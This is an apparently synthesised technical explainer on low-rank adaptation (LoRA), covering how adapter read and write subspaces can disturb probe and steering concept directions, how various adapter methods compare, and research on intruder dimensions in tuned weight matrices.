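# Low-rank adaptation and the concept directions it can disturb

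## What does a low-rank update change, and what is a concept direction?

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to fine-tune a neural network with relatively few computing resources. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a new task or behavior. A large language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers that each turn one vector into another by multiplication. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry in these matrices, while LoRA keeps them fixed and trains a small addition to some of them. Together, these additions form the adapter, which is all a user has to store for the new task.

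Researchers often look inside language models for concept directions, which are vectors in the space of a model's internal activations along which it represents something a person can name, such as whether a statement is true or whether a review is favourable. Such a vector can be used to detect the concept, and adding it to the activations can change what the model does. Finding one takes labelled examples and a lot of testing, usually on the original model, and the direction may stop working if somebody then trains an adapter. The adapter's low rank seems to be a reason to expect the direction to keep working, because an update of rank 16 can use only 16 directions out of several thousand, but how far that reasoning holds depends on some linear algebra.

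### The update and its size

Take a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, which turns an input vector x into Wx. LoRA replaces W with

W + (α/r)BA

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is a small number, such as 8 or 16, that the practitioner picks, and α is a constant that sets the scale. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the paper that introduced the method, start with random Gaussian numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Only A and B change after that. At the end one can add the product into W, and the tuned model runs as fast as the old one.

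A and B together hold mr + rn numbers, compared with mn in the full matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at r = 16, they hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the full matrix's roughly 16.8 million entries. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix at rank 4 and stored 35 megabytes per task instead of 350 gigabytes.

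Low-rank adaptation trains fewer parameters, but the product BA is still a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and adding it to W generally changes every entry. The low rank restricts the pattern of the change but not its size.

The belief that so few numbers would be enough goes back to Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), who trained about 200 parameters in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* and reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a paraphrase task. Hu and colleagues took this as a hint that the weight change in fine-tuning has a low "intrinsic rank". On two GPT-3 tasks, rank 1 did about as well as rank 64 when they adapted the query and value matrices together. The first result does not imply the second, because Aghajanyan and colleagues spread their 200 numbers at random over all the weights, which gives a change of high rank.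 Hu and colleagues did not expect a small r to suit every task, and gave the example of a task in a language other than the one used for pretraining.

### Read and write subspaces

The case r = 1 shows what the low-rank form confines. B is then a single column b and A a single row a, and for an input x the update adds

α (a·x) b

to the output. The inner product a·x is one number, and it decides how much of the fixed vector b goes in. Suppose α = 1, a = (1, 0, 2) and b = (3, −1). The input (2, 5, 1) gives a·x = 4, so the update adds (12, −4). The input (2, −7, 1) differs a great deal in its second coordinate, but a·x is again 4 and the addition is the same. With (2, 5, −1) the inner product is zero and nothing happens at all.

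At higher rank, the update is a sum of r such terms, one for each row of A and the matching column of B. Everything it adds to the output lies in the column space of B, the *write subspace*. What it adds depends only on the input's component in the row space of A, the *read subspace*. As the example illustrates, two inputs with the same projection through A receive identical contributions from the adapter (*SOS-LoRA*, 2026). With r = 16 and inputs of 4,096 dimensions, at least 4,080 independent input directions have no effect on the update's output.

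The update determines the subspaces, but not the individual columns of B or rows of A. Multiplying B on the right by any invertible r by r matrix, and A on the left by its inverse, gives the same product. Even at rank one, the signs are ambiguous, because flipping both a and b leaves the product unchanged. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), which tries to interpret single adapter vectors, has to score each vector at both signs for this reason.

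### Singular vectors

Singular value decomposition removes most of this ambiguity. It writes any matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ holds non-negative numbers on its diagonal. Applied to an input, this becomes

Wx = σ₁ (v₁·x) u₁ + σ₂ (v₂·x) u₂ + …

The matrix is a sum of terms, each of which projects the input onto an axis vᵢ, multiplies the result by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs it along the axis uᵢ. These terms have the same form as those of a LoRA update, except that the vᵢ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the uᵢ. A singular vector ranks high if its singular value is large.

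The update (α/r)BA has its own singular value decomposition, with at most r non-zero singular values. If A and B have full rank, its output axes span the write subspace and its input axes span the read subspace. In the rank-one case, the only non-zero singular value is α times the product of the lengths of a and b, or about 7.1 for the numbers above. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) decomposed the whole tuned matrix and compared it with the original. They found that LoRA-tuned matrices have singular vectors with large singular values that resemble none of the original singular vectors, and named these vectors intruder dimensions.

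### The residual stream

Concept directions are mostly found in the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer keeps for each token (a word or a piece of one). Transformers are the architecture behind most language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back through another linear projection. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. This description omits layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold that step into the neighbouring weights, except for a varying scale factor.

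Whether an adapter's write subspace lies in the residual stream depends on the matrix it modifies. The output matrix of an attention layer and the last matrix of a feed-forward layer (the down-projection) write directly to the stream, so one can compare their write subspace with a concept direction by taking inner products. The query, key and value matrices, and the first matrices of the feed-forward layer, read from the stream but write to an internal space. The adapters in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* are of this second kind. Each has a read vector of 5,120 numbers in the stream and a write vector b of 17,408 numbers inside the feed-forward layer. The layer multiplies the written vector entry by entry with a gate that depends on the input, then applies the down-projection to return the result to the stream. The vector that reaches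 the stream can therefore point in different directions for different inputs, even though b is fixed.

### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a linear classifier on activations, defined by a direction w and a threshold. It computes the reading w·h from an activation h and classifies the concept as present if the reading exceeds the threshold. A simple choice of w is the mean difference, which is the average activation on texts that have the concept minus the average on texts that lack it. Another choice is the Fisher discriminant, which adjusts the mean difference to give less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot within each class.

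A steering vector is a direction added to the activation to change the model's behaviour. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) notes that the vector is usually added to the residual stream, after a layer has added its output. The simplest form of steering adds the same vector for every input. A rank-one adapter also adds a fixed vector, but in an amount that depends on a·x. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) accordingly describes LoRA as a form of conditional steering, in which the rows of A set the conditions and the columns of B are the steering directions.

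Some evidence suggests that trained adapters behave like this. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) collected the vectors that an adapter adds at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. It plots the cosines between all pairs of these vectors for every task but one, and nearly all are close to one in absolute value, so each adapter had in effect learned to add a single direction. Each adapter was applied to only one component, at the best-performing layer for its task, so the result may not carry over to an adapter spread across a whole model.

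### Three senses in which a direction can survive

"The direction survived fine-tuning" can mean that its reading, w·h, is unchanged for the same text, that the fixed probe still classifies with the old w and threshold, or that steering along the direction still has its old effect on behaviour. The first implies the second, but not vice versa.

Suppose a probe classifies a review as favourable when its reading is above a threshold of 2. Three unfavourable reviews have readings of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and three favourable ones have readings of 3.0, 3.8 and 4.6. If an adapter raises every reading by 0.7, the highest unfavourable reading becomes 1.7 and the lowest favourable one becomes 3.7, so the probe still classifies all six reviews correctly. If the adapter raises every reading by 2.5 instead, the unfavourable readings become 2.7, 3.1 and 3.5, and the probe classifies all six reviews as favourable.

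In that second case, the probe still ranks the reviews perfectly. Many studies score probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher reading than a random negative one. Here AUROC would stay at its maximum of 1 even though a monitor with a fixed threshold would have become useless, so AUROC alone would not reveal the failure.

A rank-one adapter on a matrix that writes into the stream changes the reading at the point of writing by α (a·x)(w·b). If w is perpendicular to b, the change is zero for every input. Otherwise, the effect depends on how a·x varies between texts. If a·x is roughly equal across texts, all the readings shift by about the same amount, as in the shift described above. If it differs between the two classes, the adapter pulls their readings apart or pushes them together.

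Steering along w depends on what later layers do with the added vector, so an adapter in a late layer can change the effect of steering without changing any reading at an earlier layer. An adapter can also shift the readings and leave the steering effect intact.

Even without an adapter, the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of directions from a Fisher-type discriminant to the mean difference, and tested each direction in both roles on three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They set the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, because otherwise a direction might have looked effective only by disrupting the model more. For truthfulness and for sentiment, in all three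 models, the best probe was not the best steering direction, and steering worked better nearer the mean difference. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. How well a direction works in one role is therefore weak evidence of how well it works in the other.

### What counts as nearly perpendicular

Papers on adapters often report that two sets of directions are "nearly orthogonal", usually because their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, zero when they are perpendicular) is small. In a space of thousands of dimensions, even unrelated vectors should have a small cosine. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the cosine ρ between two random unit vectors in p dimensions has a density proportional to (1 − ρ²)^((p−3)/2). For large p, this is very close to a bell curve around zero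 with standard deviation 1/√p. For p = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

When we compare one random vector with 4,096 perpendicular unit vectors that span the space, such as the singular vectors of a square matrix, the largest absolute cosine is usually about 0.06, a little under four standard deviations from zero. A vector can be nearly perpendicular to every axis in a full set because the squares of the cosines only have to add up to one, and with 4,096 of them each can be tiny. Shuttleworth and colleagues work out the extreme case, a vector equally inclined to all n axes, whose cosine with each is 1/√n.

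*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) studies LoRA adapters on Gemma-2-9B, a model whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. It trains sparse autoencoders, networks that express activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, on the change that the adapter makes to the activations. For each direction in the new dictionary, it then finds the most similar of 16,384 directions in a dictionary for the original model. The cosine similarity of these best matches averaged about 0.071, barely above the 0.067 or so expected for the largest of 16,384 random cosines in 3,584 dimensions. The paper instead compares 0.071 with about zero, the expected value for a single random cosine, and interprets the result as weak alignment.

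Comparing whole subspaces requires a different baseline. The angles between two subspaces are called principal angles, and their cosines are the singular values of the matrix of inner products between two sets of perpendicular unit vectors, one spanning each subspace. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (2021) derives the distribution these angles approach when the subspaces are random and the dimension is large. Statisticians call the same law for the squared cosines the Wachter distribution, as *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) explains. For two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is 256/3,584, or 1/14, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. The average angle is slightly higher, about 77 degrees, and the smallest is about 59 degrees.

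Prasanth K compared subspaces of exactly this size and found a mean angle of 73.7 degrees, with 66% of the angles above 70. He reads this as confirmation that the adapter's features are substantially separated from the base model's. About three quarters of the angles between random subspaces would be above 70 degrees, so the two he measured are, if anything, slightly closer together than random ones.

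The most important comparison for a concept direction is with an adapter's write subspace. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.06 (the square root of 16/4,096) with its own projection onto a 16-dimensional subspace. So a direction unrelated to the update will be nearly, but almost never exactly, perpendicular to it, and the remaining overlap can matter if the update is large. If the adapter adds a vector of length 50 whose cosine with the unit vector w is 0.06, the reading moves by 3, which is enough to move every unfavourable review in the six-review example past the threshold.

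## Which part of weight space does each adapter method leave open?

A researcher with a concept direction w may want to compare it with an adapter's write subspace before training. Standard LoRA does not allow this because it fixes only the dimension of the read and write subspaces, at r, and the subspaces themselves are learned during training. Many variants fix more than the dimension, usually to save memory or storage, and a few fix one or both subspaces in advance. Other methods drop the low-rank form and restrict the weights in some other way, or edit the activations instead of the weights.

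### The first gradient step

LoRA's starting values, random in A and zero in B, determine what the first step can do. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output for an input x, and write s for α/r. One training example then contributes

gradient for B: s g (Ax)ᵀ

gradient for A: s (Bᵀg) xᵀ

Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-LoRA*, give both formulas for a whole batch. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, so it is zero at the start and only B moves. If G is the gradient for W itself (the sum of g xᵀ over the batch), a plain gradient step of size η sets B to −ηsGAᵀ, and the first change to the weights is

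sBA = −ηs² G AᵀA

Full fine-tuning would have changed the weights by −ηG. LoRA's first update has an extra factor, AᵀA, which sends every input direction perpendicular to the rows of A to zero, so the update acts only on the random directions in A. The columns of GAᵀ are combinations of the error vectors g, so the update's write subspace is not random. If those vectors have a component along w, the update will usually have one too, from the first step onwards.

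Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, calculate that a random read subspace captures on average a fraction r/d of the differences between a task's classes, where r is the adapter's rank and d is the input dimension. For a rank-8 adapter on BERT-base, a small language model with d = 768, that is about 1%.

A rank-one example shows how A turns afterwards. The adapter starts with a = (1, 0, 2), b = 0 and α = 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. For a training input x = (2, 5, 1) with g = (−1, 3), a·x = 4, so the gradient for b is (−4, 12) and the first step moves b to (0.4, −1.2). This step leaves a unchanged, so the adapter's output still doesn't depend on the second coordinate of its input. If the next step has the same x and g, then b·g = −4, so the gradient for a is −4x and a becomes (1.8, 2, 2.4). This turns a by about 35 degrees towards x, and the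 adapter's output now depends on the second coordinate.

In general, each row of A moves by a weighted sum of training inputs, and it moves slowly at first because B is small. In the BERT classification runs of Subedi and colleagues, the norm of A stayed within 5% of its starting value over the early epochs. The read subspace may still have moved, because a matrix can rotate without changing its norm. In their Llama-3.1-8B runs on reasoning problems, the norm grew about sixfold, so most of the final A came from training, although these runs began with an unusually small A.

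### Freezing one or both factors

To save memory, *LoRA-FA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps A at its random starting value and trains only B, so the read subspace is fixed before training. The gradient for B requires only the r numbers in Ax, so the program can discard the full input x, which it would need to train A. The method also multiplies the gradient for B by (AAᵀ)⁻¹, up to a constant, which makes each plain gradient step equal to the full fine-tuning step projected onto the row space of A.

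*LoRA-FA* claims that freezing A does not reduce expressivity, because any trained product has a close approximation B′A with the original A. This is algebraically false in general. With a = (1, 0, 2), for example, no choice of b′ gives an update that responds to the second coordinate. *CARE-LoRA* attributes weak results with LoRA-FA to this restriction. Its own method, which trains A with an approximate gradient, scored 4.3 points higher than LoRA-FA at the same rank on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and 7.4 points higher on the harder SuperGLUE. But in *LoRA-FA*'s experiments on RoBERTa-base, the frozen version averaged 87.5 on GLUE tasks, while the better of two standard LoRA baselines averaged 86.1. Each paper finds its own method ahead, so it remains unclear how freezing A affects performance in practice.

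Freezing A is less useful than freezing B for protecting a concept direction w in the residual stream, because the column space of the trained B can still become any r-dimensional subspace of the output, including one that contains w. Freezing B and training A would instead fix the subspace the adapter writes to, and a researcher could then choose a B whose columns are perpendicular to w (a later section covers methods built to protect directions). *LoRA-FA* discusses this option but favors freezing A, because training A means storing x again.

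The subspace an adapter reads can change between rounds of training even if it is frozen within each round. RAC-LoRA, one of the methods compared in *Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues, 2026), trains B against a random A, merges the product into W, draws a new A, and repeats. After k rounds, the total change is a sum of k products, and its rank can reach kr. *Beyond LoRA* also proposes "Cheap LoRA", which sets A to an r by r identity matrix followed by zeros. BA is then B followed by zeros, so training changes only the first r columns of W. A related method, PaCA, trains r columns of W directly. In both methods, the update depends on only r coordinates of the input. Across 10 pretrained models and 14 datasets, Cadenhead and colleagues found this restriction competitive with other methods that train as many parameters.

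Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, fix both subspaces. They take the top r singular vectors and values of W and train only a small matrix R between them:

W + U_r Σ_r R V_rᵀ

At rank 16, R has 256 entries. The update's output always lies in the span of the top r output singular vectors, which anyone can compute from the original model. If w is perpendicular to them, this update cannot change the reading at the point where the matrix writes, whatever the training data. Adapters in earlier layers can still change the input x, and therefore Wx.

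The theoretical argument for choosing these vectors assumes that W is roughly proportional to the average gradient of the trained model. This is hard to accept, because that gradient should be close to zero when training ends. The experiments support the choice better. Singular vectors of W worked better than random ones on several language tasks, though the two did about equally well on SST-2, a sentiment task.

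VeRA looks similar but confines much less. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2023), in *VeRA*, freeze random matrices A and B, share them across layers, and train two vectors b and d, written here as diagonal matrices:

W + Λ_b B Λ_d A

Λ_d lies between the frozen factors, but Λ_b multiplies B from the outside and rescales each output coordinate separately, which can turn the write subspace. At rank one, if B has no zero entries, b can be chosen to produce any output direction. VeRA can also use a large rank r, because each unit of rank adds only one trained number. For RoBERTa-base, whose layers are 768 wide, Kopiczko and colleagues used r = 1,024. The change to a weight matrix can then have full rank with only 768 + 1,024 = 1,792 trained numbers.

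### Choosing the starting point, the magnitude or the rank

*PiSSA* (2024) also starts from the top r singular components of W, but puts them into A and B, freezes the rest of W, and trains both factors. *MiLoRA* (2024) does the same with the smallest singular components. This is meant to preserve pretrained knowledge better, because the factors start in a subspace orthogonal to the frozen principal part.

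Neither method keeps the factors where they start. Both A and B are non-zero, so both move on the first step, and to first order (leaving out the scale s) the weights change by

−η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG)

GAᵀA reads only the initial input directions but can write anywhere that G writes, while BBᵀG can read anything that G reads but writes only to the initial output directions. The update therefore leaves the chosen subspaces immediately. The total change is the final product BA minus the initial one, so its rank can reach 2r. A concept direction perpendicular to MiLoRA's starting subspace is not guaranteed to stay perpendicular to the change.

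*OrthoGeoLoRA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaLoRA as using a form like a singular value decomposition and pruning small singular values during training, and DoRA as separating the magnitude of the weights from their direction. AdaLoRA's update to each matrix is PΛQ, with Λ diagonal. Pruning can lower the update's rank, so only the maximum is fixed beforehand. DoRA applies a LoRA update and then rescales each column of the result to a trained length. The tuned matrix is (W + sBA)D, where D is the diagonal matrix of scaling factors, so the change contains the term W(D − I), which usually has full rank. LoHa and LoKr build the update from entrywise and Kronecker products of small matrices, respectively, to reach a higher rank with few parameters.

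### Methods that confine something other than a weight subspace

Bottleneck adapters, which predate LoRA, add a small network that projects an activation y down to a few dimensions, applies a nonlinear function f, and projects back up, giving y + W↑f(W↓y). The read and write subspaces are low-dimensional and learned, as in LoRA, but the nonlinearity prevents merging the addition into W. The added network also slows the model. Hu and colleagues measured slowdowns of 21% and 30% for two adapter designs on GPT-2 medium with a single short input.

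Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), in *LARA*, leave out the nonlinearity and place the module directly on the residual stream:

h + (α/r) W↑W↓ LN(h)

where LN is layer normalisation. Every column of W↑ is a vector in the stream, so one can compare the whole write subspace with a concept direction, but only after training. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with about 2.4 million trained parameters against 2.2 million for LoRA, LARA reduced perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on code from 5.34 to 1.70, and LoRA reduced it to 1.75. Ekin and colleagues present an adjustable strength at inference as an advantage over weight-space methods, but one can scale sBA in the same way. Their measurements do show how little the rank limits the size of an effect. When they tripled the strength of modules at six layers, perplexity rose to 219.

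Bias-only tuning, also called BitFit, trains the constant vector β in Wx + β and leaves W unchanged. In a layer that writes to the residual stream, the change in β acts like a steering vector. Taken alone, it shifts each concept's reading at that point by the same amount for every input, though later layers can respond differently depending on the input. In the RoBERTa-base results that Kopiczko and colleagues compile, bias-only tuning averages 85.4 on six GLUE tasks, compared with 86.6 for LoRA.

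IA3 multiplies keys, values and inner feed-forward activations by trained vectors. For a matrix W that produces them, this is equivalent to replacing W with ΛW, where Λ is diagonal. The change, (Λ − I)W, usually has full rank. Orthogonal fine-tuning replaces W with QW, where Q is a rotation or reflection. This preserves the singular values and input singular vectors of W but changes the direction of the output singular vectors. The new reading along a concept direction w is w·(QWx) = (Qᵀw)·(Wx), which is the reading Qᵀw would have given in the original model for the same input. The reading is guaranteed to stay the same only if Q leaves w unchanged.

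Sparse update methods train only a chosen set of entries in W, and the resulting update need not have low rank. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has full rank, although 99.98% of its entries are zero.

ReFT, short for representation fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged and edits activations at chosen layers and token positions. Its best-known form is

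h + Rᵀ(Ph + c − Rh)

where R has r perpendicular unit rows and P, c and R are all trained. The edit erases the component of h in the row space of R and writes a new one there. If w is perpendicular to that space, its reading at the edited layer stays exactly the same. If w lies inside, the edit replaces the reading completely. Since R is trained, the subspace is unknown beforehand unless the practitioner decides to freeze R.

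| Method | Tuned form | Fixed before training | Learned | Is the weight change low-rank? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | W + sBA | Rank | Read and write subspaces | Yes, at most r |
| LoRA-FA | W + sBA, A frozen | Read subspace | Write subspace | Yes, at most r |
| Cheap LoRA, PaCA | r columns of W change | Input coordinates read | Write subspace | Yes, at most r |
| RAC-LoRA | W + s(B₁A₁ + … + B_kA_k) | Read subspace in each round | Write subspaces | At most kr |
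| LoRA-XS | W + U_r Σ_r R V_rᵀ | Both subspaces | R | Yes, at most r |
| VeRA | W + Λ_b B Λ_d A | Random A and B | Two scaling vectors | Only if r is small |
| PiSSA, MiLoRA | Frozen part + BA | Starting subspaces | Final subspaces | At most 2r |
| AdaLoRA | W + PΛQ | Maximum rank | Both subspaces, rank per matrix | Yes |
| DoRA | (W + sBA)D | Rank of BA | Both subspaces, column lengths | Usually not |
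| Bottleneck adapter | y + W↑f(W↓y) | Bottleneck width | Both subspaces | W unchanged |
| LARA | h + sW↑W↓LN(h) | Rank, layers | Both subspaces | W unchanged |
| Bias-only | Wx + β | W | β | W unchanged |
| IA3 | ΛW | Coordinates to scale | Λ | Usually not |
| Orthogonal fine-tuning | QW | Singular values | Q | Usually not |
| Sparse update | W + S | Positions of entries | Their values | Not necessarily |
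| ReFT | h + Rᵀ(Ph + c − Rh) | Dimension, layers, positions | Subspace and new component | W unchanged |

### Nominal and effective rank

A rank-16 LoRA adapter may not make much use of all 16 directions. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary gradient descent tends to align the columns of each factor with each other, which wastes part of the rank. The reasoning runs of Subedi and colleagues fit this description, since factor A had an effective rank of about two or less out of eight early in training.

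Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters*, examined 26 public adapters containing 684 adapted matrices. They reconstructed each update (α/r)BA, computed its singular values, and compared them with those from 999 versions made by randomly shuffling the entries of the factors. They counted a component if its singular value was improbably large compared with the shuffled versions, after correcting for testing many components. The median was one component per matrix. A simpler rule, which keeps enough components to account for 95% of the sum of squared singular values, gave a median of three.

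In four adapters for the same paraphrase task, with nominal ranks of 1, 8, 16 and 64, the audit found medians of 0, 1, 1 and 2.5 components that stood out from a shuffled baseline. An adapter may use more directions than the audit counts. A trained rank-one adapter uses one direction, but the median count at that rank was 0. The adapter's singular value is proportional to the product of the lengths of a and b, and shuffling the entries of a vector does not change its length. The randomised adapters would then have the same singular value as the real one, which would explain why the test detects nothing.

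The weaker components can still disturb a concept direction. The ones that the 95% rule discards can hold up to 5% of the update's squared size, or 22% of its size. They may or may not matter for the task. Ahnouch and Elaachak cut one adapter down to the components that passed their test, about 13% of its rank, and it answered 18 of 24 questions correctly, the same as the full adapter. When they used the 95% rule instead, which kept about twice as many components, the adapter answered 16 correctly, but a difference of two questions out of 24 means little.

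### When the starting subspace affects results

Subedi and colleagues find that the choice of singular directions matters when labelled examples are scarce. With plenty of data, the initial read subspace might hardly matter if training can turn A anyway. For such tasks, Subedi and colleagues accept one explanation for the success of methods such as PiSSA, sometimes called the magnitude principle. It holds that these methods start with larger factors and therefore make larger updates, whichever singular directions they use.

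PivotLoRA computes the r directions along which the original model's activations vary most, at the positions used for prediction, and initializes A with them and B at zero. After a few epochs, it replaces the rows of A with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace and adjusts B to keep the product the same. On BERT-base with 16 to 256 labelled examples, PivotLoRA beat standard LoRA in 29 of 30 combinations of task and sample size, compared with only 2 for PiSSA. Its average gain was 6.9 points with up to 64 examples, 3.2 with 128 or 256, and 0.4 on full training sets, where it won on three of six tasks.

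Larger updates cannot easily explain these gains, because PivotLoRA starts with a smaller A than standard LoRA. In a more direct comparison at 64 examples, Subedi and colleagues compared a random A with one started from the activation directions, using the same learning rates for both and omitting the later adjustment. Accuracy on a news-topic task was 44% with the random A and 75% with the activation directions. The comparison with standard LoRA is less clear, because part of the gap came from a shared learning-rate setting. When they tuned learning rates separately on three tasks, PivotLoRA scored 0.667 on average and LoRA scored 0.622.

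The gain over LoRA also tended to be larger when the starting subspace contained more of the difference between classes. Subedi and colleagues measure this with ρ, the fraction of the squared distances between the class means and the overall mean that remains after projection onto the subspace. ρ reached 0.84 on the best-aligned task, compared with about 0.01 for a random subspace. Its correlation with the gain was 0.93, though across only seven tasks.

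With two classes, ρ is the squared cosine between the difference between the class means and its projection onto the read subspace. When ρ is high, the adapter starts by reading a direction close to the one a researcher might use as a probe for the same classes, so the amount it writes will tend to differ between them.

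## What are intruder dimensions, and which methods produce them?

An adapter's rank limits how many directions it can write to, but not how prominent those directions become in the tuned matrix. Intruder dimensions are high-ranking singular vectors of the tuned matrix that resemble none of the original matrix's singular vectors, and they are a sign of such prominence. Shuttleworth and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) count them with a fixed procedure.

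### How to count them

The count uses the output axes (left singular vectors) of the two matrices, and has four steps:

1. Compute the singular value decompositions of the original matrix W and the tuned matrix W + ΔW.
2. Take the k output axes of the tuned matrix with the largest singular values. The usual choice is k = 10.
3. For each of these, compute the cosine with every output axis of W, ignoring signs, and keep the largest.
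4. Count the axis as an intruder if this largest cosine is below a threshold ε, usually 0.5.

The test compares each tuned singular vector with all the original ones, not just the one of the same rank, so a change of order alone does not make a vector an intruder. If training only moves the fifth singular vector to first place, its largest cosine with the original vectors is still one.

Comparing singular values alone could easily miss an intruder. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) finds that methods in the LoRA family roughly preserve the singular values of the original weights. New singular vectors can still appear, because an update of rank r can shift the sorted list of singular values by at most r places, apart from the top r values, which can grow freely. The paper also resets the singular values of tuned models to their values before tuning while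 keeping the tuned singular vectors. At the largest adapter sizes, this changed task performance by no more than one percentage point in both language models and an image generator, so most of what the adapters learned for the task was in the singular vectors.

### An example in 100 dimensions

Let W be a 100 by 100 diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are evenly spaced from 0.99 to 1.01. Its singular vectors are the 100 coordinate axes. Let u be the unit vector with 0.1 in every coordinate, and add the rank-one update 5uuᵀ to W. This raises each of the 10,000 entries by only 0.05.

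The tuned matrix has one singular value of about 6, and the other 99 are between 0.99 and 1.01. The singular vector for the large value is almost exactly u, so its cosine with each of the old axes is about 0.1. This is well below 0.5, which makes the vector an intruder. Yet u is a sum of the old axes and lies in their span, as does every vector here, because the 100 axes span the whole space. An intruder is "new" because it does not line up with any single old vector, but it need not lie outside their span.

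An update can create a large new singular value without creating an intruder. For example, if the update is 5 times the projector onto the first coordinate axis, the top singular value is again about 6, but the original matrix already had its singular vector, so the intruder count is zero. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, tested this by adding artificial updates of equal size to about 24 matrices of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. When the update was concentrated along an existing singular vector from the middle of the spectrum, a new large singular value appeared but never an intruder. A concentrated update in a generic direction produced intruders in every matrix once it was strong enough. The next section covers the strength required.

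### The original counts

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained the small language model RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, using LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64 as well as full fine-tuning, and brought the models to about the same accuracy. When LoRA's scaling factor α was set to twice the rank r, models trained at low ranks had many intruder dimensions, and those trained at rank 64 had few or none. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none.

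For larger models, they analysed weights that others had released. Four were versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, one with rank-16 LoRA, one with rank-64 QLoRA (LoRA on top of a compressed base model), and two with full fine-tuning. The rest were versions of LLaMA2-7B trained on code or mathematics. LoRA models had intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256, while the fully fine-tuned models again had almost none. A LoRA model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048, half the width of LLaMA2-7B, had none.

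The one exception among the language models was LLaMA2-7B trained on a set of programming instructions, where the fully fine-tuned and LoRA versions had similar numbers of intruders when the count went beyond the top few singular vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute this to the large shift from natural language to code.

### Rank and learning rate

In the RoBERTa results, higher ranks produced fewer intruders, but at least part of this decline could be due to the learning rate, which fell as the rank rose. Shuttleworth and colleagues kept the product of α and the learning rate at 0.0024. With α = 2r, this gives a learning rate of 0.0012 at rank 1 and about 0.00002 at rank 64. In a separate experiment at rank 8, they varied only the learning rate and found that higher rates led to more intruders, although the models had similar accuracy after five epochs.

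Xie and Alanwar found the opposite trend in their main runs, which kept the learning rate at 0.0002 and again used α = 2r. In Mistral-7B trained on mathematics, the share of matrices with at least one intruder dimension rose from 49% at rank 8 to 91% at rank 256. At a fixed rank, the share also rose steeply with the learning rate.

| Mistral-7B adapter | Learning rate | Matrices with an intruder |
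|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.0002 | 49% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.0002 | 61% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.0002 | 66% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.0002 | 75% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.0002 | 91% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.000025 | 0% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.00005 | 3% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.0001 | 27% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.0008 | 100% |
| DoRA, rank 64 | 0.0002 | 64% |
| rsLoRA, rank 64 | 0.0002 | 96% |

The constant α also affects intruder dimensions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed it at 8 for every rank, RoBERTa reached the same accuracy but had intruders at all ranks, including very large ones. The updates also had a lower effective rank, which estimates from the singular values how many directions carry the update. At rank 768, the effective rank was mostly below 50 with α = 8 and above 100 with α = 2r, compared with above 400 for full fine-tuning.

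A smaller α produces more intruders even though it makes the multiplier α/r smaller, possibly because A moves further in each step. If these runs also kept the product of α and the learning rate at 0.0024, the learning rate at rank 64 was 16 times higher with α = 8 than with α = 128. The optimizer was Adam, whose step size barely depends on the scale of the gradient, so A would move 16 times as far per step. The higher learning rate and the lower multiplier would cancel out in the effect of B.

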